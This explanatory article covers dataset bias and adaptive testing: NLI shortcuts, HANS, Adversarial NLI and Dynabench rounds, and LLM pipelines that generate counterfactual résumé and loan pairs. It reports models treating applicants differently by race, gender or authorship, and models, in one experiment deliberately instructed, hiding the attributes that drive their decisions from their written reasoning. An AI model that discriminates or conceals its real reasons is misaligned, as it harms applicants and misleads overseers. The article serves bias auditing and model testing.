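# Detecting and correcting dataset bias by repeatedly testing updated models

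## Dataset bias and why a fixed test stops revealing it

Dataset bias is a systematic skew in training or test data that a model can learn instead of the intended task. During training, a model learns whatever patterns help it predict the right answers, whether they belong to the task or got into the data by accident. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls the result a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare models, but fails under harder conditions such as real use.

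Large modern datasets also have such skews. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated an experiment proposed by Torralba and Efros in 2011, in which a neural network has to tell which of several image collections a picture came from. If the three collections used were all fair samples of the visual world, the network could do little better than one in three. It was right for 84.7% of pictures that weren't in its training data. This doesn't prove that the differences between collections hurt performance on any particular task, but a model can use them.

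The problem is easier to follow in two small cases, a language model that treats the word "not" as a sign of contradiction and a résumé screener that responds to applicants' names.

### The word "not" and the hypothesis-only test

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they relate. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which contains about 550,000 such pairs. Each crowd worker received a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

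People fall into habits when they do this quickly. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she is *not* taking money for them. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call such patterns annotation artifacts. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, they found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction, while entailed hypotheses tend to use more general words ("animal" for "dog") and neutral ones often add a purpose. The instructions probably reinforced these habits. Their sample entailment for two dogs in a field described animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" are both among the words most closely tied to entailment in the finished corpus.

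A model that learns from this data can label many examples correctly by answering "contradiction" whenever it meets "not". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses this shortcut as its example of the problem. Such a model would answer "contradiction" for the premise "The shop is closed" and the hypothesis "The shop is not open", even though the premise entails the hypothesis. Yet every example it learned from may be labelled correctly. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, the fault is in the mix of examples, so checking them one at a time won't find it.

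The hypothesis-only test reveals this bias by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone and measuring how well it predicts the labels. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without reading the premise, so the classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, that guess is right 34.3% of the time, but a simple classifier using only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis reached 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a successor corpus with more varied text, the figures were 35.4% and 53.9%.

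Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets and beat the guess on six of them. On one, the classifier without premises even beat the best published result, 86.6% against 80.6%. To trace the leak, they computed for each word $w$ and label $l$ the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w,l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

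When three labels are equally common, each has a probability of about one third given an uninformative word. If a label's probability given some word is close to 1, that word alone is enough to predict the label.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not fix this. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had three language models rewrite part of SNLI, and hypothesis-only classifiers then reached 86–96%. These classifiers were stronger than the simple one that reached 67% in 2018, so comparing the scores overstates the difference between human and machine authors. Dataset builders still run hypothesis-only tests. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a Southeast Asian NLI dataset, reports scores of 21–29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. Even such low scores only rule out give-aways in the hypothesis that the tested models could exploit.

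### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

Some shortcuts depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so the hypothesis-only test can't detect them. McCoy and colleagues suspected that NLI models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is built from the premise's words. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". In the MultiNLI training data, they counted 2,158 examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could learn a negation shortcut for them and keep the overlap rule.

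Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 sentence pairs from thirty templates. Word overlap, or one of two narrower versions of it, points to the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half. They tested four models, including BERT, which was then state of the art on MultiNLI at about 84%. All four were almost always right where the shortcut works but mostly scored under 10% where it fails, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% to linguists' 97%, but their errors fell about equally on both halves.

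The result still held in *UNMASK* (2026), where BERT with ordinary training scored between 1% and 10% on the three kinds of HANS item for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### When a shortcut becomes a social harm

The résumé screener raises a different kind of problem, social bias, which is a systematic difference in how a model treats people by group, such as race, gender or religion. Economists have long tested employers for it by sending out matched applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted this method to language models, using 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles built for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair matched in education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give each candidate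 a phone screen.

A counterfactual pair is two inputs meant to differ only in the attribute under test. The detail that signals the attribute, here the name, is the cue. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names. Its answers for the two candidates differed in 1,396 pairs, and in 953 of those it answered yes only for the candidate with the White name.

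An NLI item has a right answer, but there is no known right answer to whether an invented job applicant should get a callback. The applicant's name should not affect the decision, so evidence of bias has to come from comparing the model's responses to paired applications with different names. These differences are small and fragile. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran across hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the model to rank applicants rather than rate them affected the results about as much as the demographic cue did.

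Misreading "not" causes errors that don't fall on any one group of people. A shortcut becomes a social harm when it relies on a feature that correlates with group membership and the output is used to make decisions about people. For example, a hiring screener might learn that past recruiters rejected applicants with gaps in their employment history, and some applicants have gaps because they were ill. On June 22, 2026, a US federal judge let a claim of this sort go forward against Workday, a maker of hiring software, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. The plaintiffs allege that such gaps serve as "proxy indicators" of disability. Workday denies the claims, and the court has not ruled on whether they are true.

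Deleting the obvious cue does little to prevent bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested nine language models on 620 résumés and reports that ordinary prose still revealed applicants' sociocultural background, with a recovery rate of 0.757, when the listed language skills were identical.

Some social biases have causes other than a skewed dataset. A model's treatment of names, for example, may also come from later training meant to shape its behaviour, and auditors cannot distinguish the two sources by examining the model's answers.

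### How a fixed test fails

The most basic problem is that the test often shares the skew of the training data. Developers usually collect one body of examples and set part of it aside for testing, so the "not" rule raises the test score just as it did in training. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 86.5% overall, but 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

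A purpose-built test like HANS avoids this, but only for shortcuts that its designers thought of. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, found that GPT-4 scored 100% on the word-overlap items where the shortcut fails. On ordinary items it scored 85.6%, which fell to 54.3% when the researchers added an irrelevant clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. Some of the drop probably came from the oddity of the added text, since padding without negation also lowered the score, to 67.4%. Testing GPT-4 on the overlap items alone would have missed this weakness.

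Then there is what developers do once a test matters to them. They train on examples like its items, or they keep whichever version scores best, which overfits the model to the test even if no item ever enters the training data. McCoy and colleagues tried the training route on purpose. They added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training data and retrained their models, most of which then did very well on HANS. From that score alone, a developer could not tell whether a model had dropped the overlap rule or had learned thirty templates. (The authors saw the problem and ran further experiments with some templates withheld.)

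Scores also hit a ceiling. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) recounts that GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes NLI, saturated within a year of its release. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MultiNLI predictions that counted as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and found some ambiguity in every one. When the remaining errors are this ambiguous, the test largely measures agreement with one of several defensible labels. High scores need not result from test text leaking into the training data, and the same study found almost no inflation from such leaks in the two models it checked. But a test near its ceiling can reveal little of what a model still gets wrong. The clearest exception among the study's benchmarks was Adversarial NLI, which people had written specifically to defeat the models of its day. No model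 scored above 70% on it.

Finally, a new version may acquire a bias that no test item covers, and sometimes the correction causes it. If a developer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed examples, as Gururangan and colleagues note, and the model can learn the opposite shortcut. Something like this seems to have happened to BERT when McCoy and colleagues left certain sentence types out of the extra training data. It scored 0% on passive sentences whose correct answer was entailment, an error that a test made up only of the old failures would have missed. This was probably because the passive sentences it did train on so often had the other answer.

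Hiring models have changed in the same unplanned way. Of the thirteen later models that Gao and colleagues tested, none significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (two of those nine results are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons). Gao and colleagues suspect changes in post-training, but their study design cannot confirm this. They detected the reversal because they measured the gap in both directions, whereas a test that checked only for favouring White names would have missed it.

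*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports that language models screening résumés favor the ones they wrote themselves. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, had language models produce their own versions, and then used the same models as screeners. The measured bias toward a model's own version over the human original was 67% to 82% across major models, even after the researchers controlled for quality. A name-swap test would not have caught this preference, because both résumés in a pair have the same author and the preference cancels out.

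### The loop

The obvious response is to let the test change along with the model. Dynabench, the web platform that Kiela and colleagues built, is one worked-out version, and its procedure comes down to a loop:

1. Take the current version of the model as the target model.
2. Have a generator, meaning people or a program, write new test examples against it.
3. Have other people check the examples. The share that the model gets wrong and the checkers get right is the fooling rate.
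4. Use those failures to correct the model, usually by adding them to its training data.
5. Make the corrected version the new target model and return to step 2.

One pass through these steps is called a round. Against the "not" model, a writer might try the closed-shop example, see the model fail, and write fifty variations. After retraining, negation may no longer make the model fail, so the writer has to look for something else. The résumé screener needs a different check at step 3 because its items have no right answer. The checkers instead confirm that the two résumés in each pair differ only in the cue. The evidence of bias is the gap between the screener's results for the two versions, measured over many pairs.

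The loop has to show which biases the current model has and whether the correction removed the ones already found. Fresh examples are good for finding biases, but they are a poor measure of a correction because each version of the model faces different examples. If the fooling rate is lower in round three, the model may have improved, or the writer may have run out of ideas.

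## How people write test examples against the current model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write the examples for *Adversarial NLI* in three rounds. They kept records of each round that let a reader follow the writing closely and see where it goes wrong.

### Writing, checking and retraining

Each writer for Adversarial NLI (ANLI) saw a short passage as the premise and a required label. The writer typed a hypothesis meant to fit that label, then saw the model's answer and its probability for each label. If the model was wrong, the writer noted why they thought it had failed, and the task ended. If the model was right, the writer tried another hypothesis, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.

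One passage from the first round said that an Australian teaching hospital "will integrate" clinical care, education and research. The writer, who had to produce a statement that the passage entailed, wrote that the hospital had still not integrated the three. The model labeled the statement a contradiction, an error that would be expected from a model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction.

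Two other people then labelled each apparent error. If both agreed with the writer, the researchers kept the example, and if only one did, a third person broke the tie. If both chose the same different label, they could overrule the writer, but the example could then be used only for training. The researchers discarded examples on which nobody agreed. In the hospital example, both checkers chose entailment.

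The test sets contained only confirmed errors. The training data also included the sentences the model had classified correctly, which nobody checked. Nie and colleagues then trained a new model on the old and new data together and started the next round against it.

The first target model was BERT, and the later targets were versions of RoBERTa, a stronger successor. In those later rounds, the system picked one of several RoBERTa copies at random for each turn so that writers couldn't learn the quirks of one copy.

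| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa copies | RoBERTa copies, retrained with round 2 data |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, transcripts, how-to articles |
| Examples in the dataset | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Apparent errors, before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Fooling rate (confirmed errors) | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
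| Mean tries per confirmed error | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |

The fooling rate more than halved after the first round. It rose slightly in round three overall, but kept falling on that round's Wikipedia passages, to 6.92%. Nie and colleagues point out that this rate measures a model's quality only if the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages stay constant. The passages, the pay and the permitted number of tries all changed across these rounds.

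The next table gives the accuracy of several models on the three test sets. Random guessing would score 33.3%. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the researchers added from round two onwards. The results are from 2019, and the models are now obsolete.

| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MultiNLI (target in round 1) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
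| RoBERTa: the same, FEVER, round 1 (target in round 2) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa: the same, round 2 (target in round 3) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| BERT: all of the above, round 3 | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet, a rival design: all data | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa: all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

Every target model does badly on its own round's test set, because the set consists of examples that the model or its copies got wrong. BERT gives a fairer measure of round three, because writers were no longer targeting it by then. Adding the data from rounds one and two to its original training raised its round-three score from 28.8% to 33.4%, which is chance level. Adding round three's own training data raised it to 46.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from examples of the same round, though the new kinds of passage may explain part of this.

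ANLI also has its own annotation artifacts. A RoBERTa classifier trained on only the hypotheses from SNLI and MultiNLI scored 29–33% on ANLI's three test sets, so the artifacts in those older datasets no longer helped. When trained on ANLI's hypotheses instead, the classifier scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. In rounds two and three, the full RoBERTa model beat a hypothesis-only version with the same training data by only 2.6 and 1.6 points. Nie and colleagues take the small gap as a sign of how hard the test sets are, and they concede that some bias remains in how people phrase hypotheses.

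### Dynabench as a standing platform

ANLI was a single collection effort, but Dynabench made the procedure permanent on a website where a new round could begin whenever better models correctly answered most of the examples that had fooled earlier models. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) announced it with tasks for NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. Writers saw the model's answer almost immediately and could inspect which words had influenced it most.

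The platform's main measure is the validated model error rate, which is the fooling rate under another name:

$$\text{vMER} = \frac{\text{model errors that other people confirm}}{\text{all examples written}}$$

Without the confirmation step, the writer alone decides what counts as an error. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports the model's error rate with and without confirmation, for questions about photographs that crowd workers wrote on Dynabench. Of 75,669 questions, the writers claimed that 43.71% had fooled the model, and checkers confirmed 37.69%. In ANLI's second round, the unchecked rate was twice the confirmed rate.

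Checking only the model's apparent errors misses some mislabelled examples. If a writer picks the wrong label and the model makes the same mistake, the example counts as a success for the model and nobody checks it. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting that also sends examples counted as successes to checkers, but whoever runs the task has to switch it on.

Kiela and colleagues reported validated error rates from 33.24% for NLI to 43.90% for hate speech, but warned against comparing rates across tasks because the interfaces and target models differed. Even the NLI rate is hard to interpret. ANLI supplied about 169,000 of the 170,294 NLI examples, but Nie and colleagues had reported an overall fooling rate of 9.52% for ANLI, so the two papers must have counted differently.

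By 2022 the platform had hosted 24 tasks, 38 rounds and 559,229 examples from 5,595 crowd workers, according to Thrush and colleagues. They made it possible for researchers to set up a task with a short configuration file instead of months of programming. The researchers still had to find and pay their own writers.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks, later took over Dynabench's development. Some users wanted only the leaderboard, including the organisers of a large machine-translation contest, who collected no data on the platform. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes the same kind of use for a contest in training language models on small amounts of text. The goals of MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* include three new Dynabench tasks a year and a "sustainable funding model".

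### "We can add a new round"

Meta AI (2020) introduced ANLI and said that if a model was biased or overfitted, "we can add a new round", which was supposed to make the task "impossible to saturate". Kiela and colleagues went further and expected writers who exploit a model's weaknesses to fix any bias "in the limit".

The launch announcement for Dynabench gives the example of a model that answers "2" to every question beginning "how many". Writers would notice this at once and produce plenty of counterexamples. Training the model on those would weaken the bias, and the writers would then look for another weakness.

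This works for the "2" habit because one wrong answer is enough to expose it and almost anyone would think of asking the question. Other biases are harder to notice, even for somebody who has just run into one. The writer of the hospital example explained that the institutions were getting together but hadn't integrated their systems yet. That is a reason why the label is right. It doesn't touch on why the model got it wrong, and it doesn't mention negation, although a linguist who later annotated the example did. (For a fourth NLI round, Dynabench asked writers to explain the label and the model's failure separately.)

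A writer can supply a useful training example without understanding it, but a few accidental examples may not be enough to correct the bias. Getting many on purpose requires somebody to recognise the pattern.

ANLI offers a rough check on whether models improve most on what the writers chose to test. Nie and colleagues ran RoBERTa, trained with and without the ANLI data, on separate stress tests for known weaknesses. The writers had favoured examples about numbers, and with the ANLI data the score on numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%. On the negation test, the score on one half rose from 61.9% to 62.2% and the other stayed at 61.9%. Negation had appeared in only 6% of the hypotheses in round one's development set, compared with 16% in MultiNLI's. The word overlap score fell by about half a point. Nie and colleagues list negation and word overlap among the tests on which ANLI training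 seemed particularly useful, but in their results three rounds of ANLI data gave RoBERTa no real gain on either of these well-known NLI biases.

Writing examples against the current model is least promising for social bias. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in only about one pair in 17. A writer who tries ten such pairs at random has a 55% chance of seeing no difference in any of them. If a pair does show a difference, there is nearly a one in three chance that it favours the candidate with the Black name, against the overall trend. The writer could not recognise the bias from any single pair, because it is a small imbalance across thousands of pairs. A new round would find it only if somebody had already suspected it and designed the round to measure it.

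### Ambiguous examples that count as errors

Even a writer who looks in the right place can mistake a bad or disputable example for a model error. In the three rounds of ANLI, checkers confirmed 18.3, 8.1 and 8.6 errors per hundred examples. Subtracting these from the apparent errors leaves 11.4, 8.5 and 8.9 unconfirmed. The confirmed share fell from 62% in round one to about 49% in each of the later rounds, so as the target model improved, a larger share of its apparent errors came from bad or disputable examples.

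Checking filters out many of these, but two or three people are a coarse filter. Suppose each checker independently picks the writer's label with probability $p$. Under ANLI's rule, the example passes if the first two checkers both agree with the writer, or if one of them does and the third agrees too:

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^2 + 2p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

An example that splits people evenly ($p = 0.5$) passes half the time. Even if the checkers guessed at random among the three labels, about 26% of examples would pass. Real checkers do far better, and an expert who reviewed 500 of the accepted examples per round flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable. Still, with a fooling rate of 8%, a small number of such examples can distort the result.

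Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo (2023), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird*, show that people looking for model errors can submit many ambiguous examples. Ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of an image and a label that they thought an image classifier might have got wrong. The researchers collected at least 19 ratings for each pair, and for 4,104 pairs (38%) the raters did not reach a clear majority either way. The label "coach" was ambiguous in 187 of 215 cases. This ambiguity is unsurprising given the instructions, because an image that is hard for a person to classify also looks like one that a machine would get wrong.

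More raters can reveal this kind of disagreement, but they can't resolve it if the task is unclear. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes a German hate-speech dataset whose annotators wrote their first round on Dynabench without guidance. Writers and checkers disagreed on 208 of 2,175 examples, partly because it was unclear whether migrants from countries such as France or the United States counted as a protected group, and partly because some examples quoted hate speech without showing the author's view of it. The researchers had to refine the definitions and adjust the labels of examples that had already passed. This is a serious problem for a test of social bias, because the definition of a protected group also determines what counts as a failure.

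### Tricks, pay and rising costs

ANLI's writers received a standard rate plus a bonus for each confirmed model error. *Models in the Loop* (2021), a study of question answering, used a similar bonus. Such a bonus pays as much for the tenth example of a known weakness as for the first example of a new one, and the tenth takes less thought, so a sensible writer who finds a trick will keep using it until it stops working.

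The writers on ANLI seem to have done this with dates and ages. Wikipedia articles tend to open with a date, and 38% and 32% of the examples the researchers analysed in the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities. One writer, given a passage about a 2004 remake of the 1978 film *Toolbox Murders*, claimed that it was both 41 and 15 years old. This fooled the model, and both checkers agreed with the writer, whose note explained that the year was 2019, so the label was out of date within a year. In round three the share of numerical examples fell to 10% according to the paper's table, or 17% according to its text. Retraining may have made the trick less effective, but the passages had also changed, and fewer of them contained numbers.

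A trick may also work on only one copy of a model. Sheng and colleagues tested a second copy of their target, with the same design but a different random starting point. It scored 26.6% on the finished test set, while the copy that the writers had faced scored 10.3%. The researchers suspect that the writers partly overfitted to that copy. However, the researchers had also tuned the second copy using examples from the new dataset, which could explain some of the difference. The other models all did poorly, mostly scoring 25–29% against 91% for people, so the writers had found many weaknesses that the models shared.

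Researchers have tried several ways to get more varied examples from writers. In Dynabench's sentiment task, writers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more diverse language than those who started from nothing. The hate-speech team hired and trained analysts instead of using crowd workers. In the later rounds of the German project, annotators checked translated examples and newspaper sentences that had already tricked the model, so they no longer had to invent everything. Paying writers directly to cover a range of biases would be harder, since somebody would first have to list the biases, and the writers would then have little reason to look beyond the list.

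Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They expect the cost to rise as models get harder to fool, but argue that the examples may be worth the price if they stay useful for longer. The cost of each confirmed failure rises faster than the cost of each example, because fewer attempts produce one. A developer who wants 1,000 confirmed failures has to pay for about 5,500 attempts at the fooling rate of ANLI's first round, and about 14,500 at the rate for Wikipedia passages in round three.

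## How language models generate and check bias tests

Revealing a small imbalance takes thousands of résumé pairs, which a program can write. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of language models that doesn't need anyone to suspect a bias first. The pipeline takes a collection of job or loan applications, proposes attributes that might affect the target model's decisions, and tests each attribute on hundreds or thousands of counterfactual pairs.

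"Bias" here means any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, whether fair or not. A lender that prefers high incomes is biased in this sense. People still have to decide which shifts amount to social bias.

### From a pile of applications to counterfactual pairs

The pipeline first sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts. It then gives three from each cluster, 30 in all, to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. o3 proposes attributes that might influence the decision, without access to the target model's answers. For each attribute, it also writes two editing instructions, one that moves a text towards the attribute and one that moves it away. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, applies both instructions to the same application to produce a counterfactual pair. In a test of gender, for example, GPT-4.1-mini might change "Neil" to "Neila" or swap the pronouns after the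 name.

For hiring, o3 proposed 260 attributes. Three were duplicates, and the next step removed 167 of the rest because their pairs contained confounds, meaning other differences that could change the decision on their own. A third model, GPT-5.2, rates up to 100 pairs per attribute on a scale of 1 to 5, and the attribute is kept only if at least 75% of its pairs score 4 or 5.

The rejected tests show how hard it is to change one thing at a time. To vary the prestige of an applicant's school, GPT-4.1-mini gave one version a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other an associate degree from a community college, so the degree level changed too. It shortened a résumé by deleting accomplishments. It made an applicant look older by adding two decades of work history, and none of the age pairs passed.

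When the pipeline removes a bad test, it doesn't write a replacement, so the bias can go untested. A cleaner test of age could use a date of birth, for example, but unless o3 also proposed a second version, a real age bias in the target model would go unnoticed.

Some doubtful pairs also pass the check. One researcher rated 75 pairs by hand and came within a point of GPT-5.2's rating on 80% of them, but a one-point difference can change the result, since a 3 fails and a 4 passes. One attribute that passed was the ability to speak Spanish, which raised acceptance by 4.0 percentage points when QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, screened the résumés. The edited résumés sometimes gained a line about translating technical documents, which could signal ethnicity but is also work experience.

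Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding other languages instead, and tested 200 pairs per language on each of four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while the effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to 2.0 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by 0 to 2.5 in the others. This may reflect an ethnic component, but none of the effects passed the pipeline's full statistical test, and QwQ-32B was not one of the four models.

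### Counting the decisions that flip

The target model answers yes or no to both texts in a pair. If the answers agree, the pair says nothing about which version the model prefers, so the test uses only the pairs where the decision flips. Some decisions flip by chance, because the model's answers vary from one run to the next. But if the attribute makes no difference, these flips should go each way about equally often. McNemar's test measures how surprising the imbalance is. With $b$ flips in favour of one version and $c$ in favour of the other,

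$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Suppose a résumé screener judges 1,000 pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. In 60 pairs it accepts only the résumé with the first kind of name, and in 30 it accepts only the résumé with the second. The acceptance rates differ by $(60-30)/1000$, or 3 points, and $\chi^2 = 900/90 = 10$. If names had no effect, an imbalance at least this large would occur with probability $p \approx 0.0016$.

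A pipeline that tests 40 attributes at the usual threshold of 0.05 will produce two false alarms on average even if the model has no biases, so this result is less convincing than it would be if names were the only attribute tested. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/40 = 0.00125$. The p-value for the name effect is slightly above this corrected threshold.

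The same 90 flips would have passed if the generator had proposed 31 attributes or fewer, so every extra idea makes all the other biases a little harder to confirm. The remedy is more data. At the same rates, 2,000 pairs would give $\chi^2 = 20$ and a $p$ below 0.00001. The preference for White names that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo is smaller than the one in this example, but with 24,024 pairs behind it, its $\chi^2$ is about 186. (Many of those pairs share a job posting, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the formula suggests.)

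To save money, Arcuschin and colleagues test in stages, starting with about 200 pairs per attribute and doubling the sample each time. Looking at the results repeatedly gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm, so they set much stricter thresholds for the early stages:

$$\alpha_s = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha'/2}}{\sqrt{t_s}}\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha'$ is the Bonferroni threshold, $z_{\alpha'/2}$ is the matching normal cut-off, $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, and $t_s$ is the share of the available applications used so far. With 40 attributes and half of the applications used, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.000005. The pipeline also drops an attribute early if a simulation gives it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, these rules cut the cost of testing everything in full by about a third.

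The strict threshold of 0.001 makes small biases hard to detect. When a fifth of the pairs flip, the upper end of what the researchers observed, an effect has to be about 4.6 points to have an 80% chance of detection with 1,600 pairs. The average detected effect was 3.4 points, so the pipeline probably misses many biases as large as the ones it reports.

### The direction of the effects

The researchers ran the pipeline on seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The résumés came from an earlier study by Karvonen and Marks, who had already found gender and race biases in them by hand. The loan and university applications were synthetic.

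| | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,336 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Attributes proposed | 260 | 256 | 131 |
| Attributes left after removing duplicates and confounds | 90 | 152 | 79 |
| Models that favoured women | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Models that favoured minority applicants | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Other effects | Spanish (1 model) | Good English (3 models), formal tone (2 models) | None |

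In total there were 52 effects of between 1.5 and 6.0 points. Of these, 46 concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion, and all 46 favoured women or minority applicants. The 46 effects are not all independent. Claude Sonnet 4's four gender effects in hiring, for example, came from four ways of signalling gender on the same set of résumés. Still, the pattern agrees with the reversal that Gao and colleagues found in newer hiring models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. All the résumés were for software jobs, so the results don't show whether the models would favour women applying for nursing jobs.

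About a third of the 52 effects have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, which is odd for results that passed such a strict test. This is probably because the method for calculating the intervals treats the two halves of each pair as unrelated samples, which makes the intervals too wide.

### Dropping attributes that the model cites

The pipeline also drops any attribute that the target model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers. GPT-5-mini checks the answers for these citations, first for the original applications and later for the pairs where the decision flipped. The pipeline has this filter because Arcuschin and colleagues built it to find influences that a model leaves out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

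One loan application that passed the filter came from a janitor in Dayton, Ohio, who reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it for suspected fraud when the text described him as Caucasian, but approved it, describing the same income as strong, when the text described him as African American. Ethnicity changed this model's approval rate by 6.0 percentage points, but the model cited it in only 1.7% of the decisions that flipped.

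This filter removes too much for someone looking for social bias. In one hiring test, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the main results, but the filter excluded it because the model cited it in 79% of its answers. Grok 4.1 Fast has no reported effects in university admissions, largely because its answers mention demographics so openly. It cited one race attribute in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, and sometimes named diversity as a point in an applicant's favour. GPT-4.1 cited the same attribute in 6.0%, so its 2.6-point race effect appears in the results. These results don't show which of the two models treats applicants more equally. A developer who wants to correct a model should keep the cited attributes on a separate list instead of discarding them.

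GPT-5-mini, the reader, also makes mistakes. Its judgments matched two human annotators' consensus on 84 of 100 answers, and it mostly erred by counting an attribute as cited when it wasn't. Grok's answers sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, which could be enough to trigger the filter.

### Planting biases to test the pipeline

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's biases, so researchers can't count how many the pipeline misses. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore planted known biases by instructing Gemma 3 27B to approve loans for applicants with a certain attribute and reject those with its opposite. They used 20 attributes, each in both directions, and told the model either to hide the bias or to state it openly, which made 80 cases.

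The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, or 85%, and got the direction right each time. It correctly excluded all 40 open ones. In each of the six misses, the effect was statistically clear, but GPT-5-mini misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the attribute.

The 85% figure doesn't apply to natural biases. The model was instructed to "always" approve or reject, which should produce a much larger effect than the few points seen elsewhere. The 20 attributes also came from the list that o3 had already proposed, so the experiment couldn't test whether o3 would miss the right attribute. Every case contained a bias, so the experiment didn't measure how often unbiased models would be flagged by mistake.

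Repeating the whole search on the same model is a better guide to ordinary use. Over five runs on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds, the pipeline found a gender bias in loan decisions every time and a preference for good English four times, but a preference for minority applicants only twice. No two runs found opposite biases. Rewording the test pairs can also change the measured effect. When the researchers rewrote the pairs for one gender attribute in hiring three times, the effects were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

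### Generators that use the model's answers

o3 proposes its attributes before the target model has answered anything, so it can't follow up on a weakness revealed by the answers. An adaptive generator uses the answers to choose the next test, much as a writer for Adversarial NLI would try another example after the model got one right.

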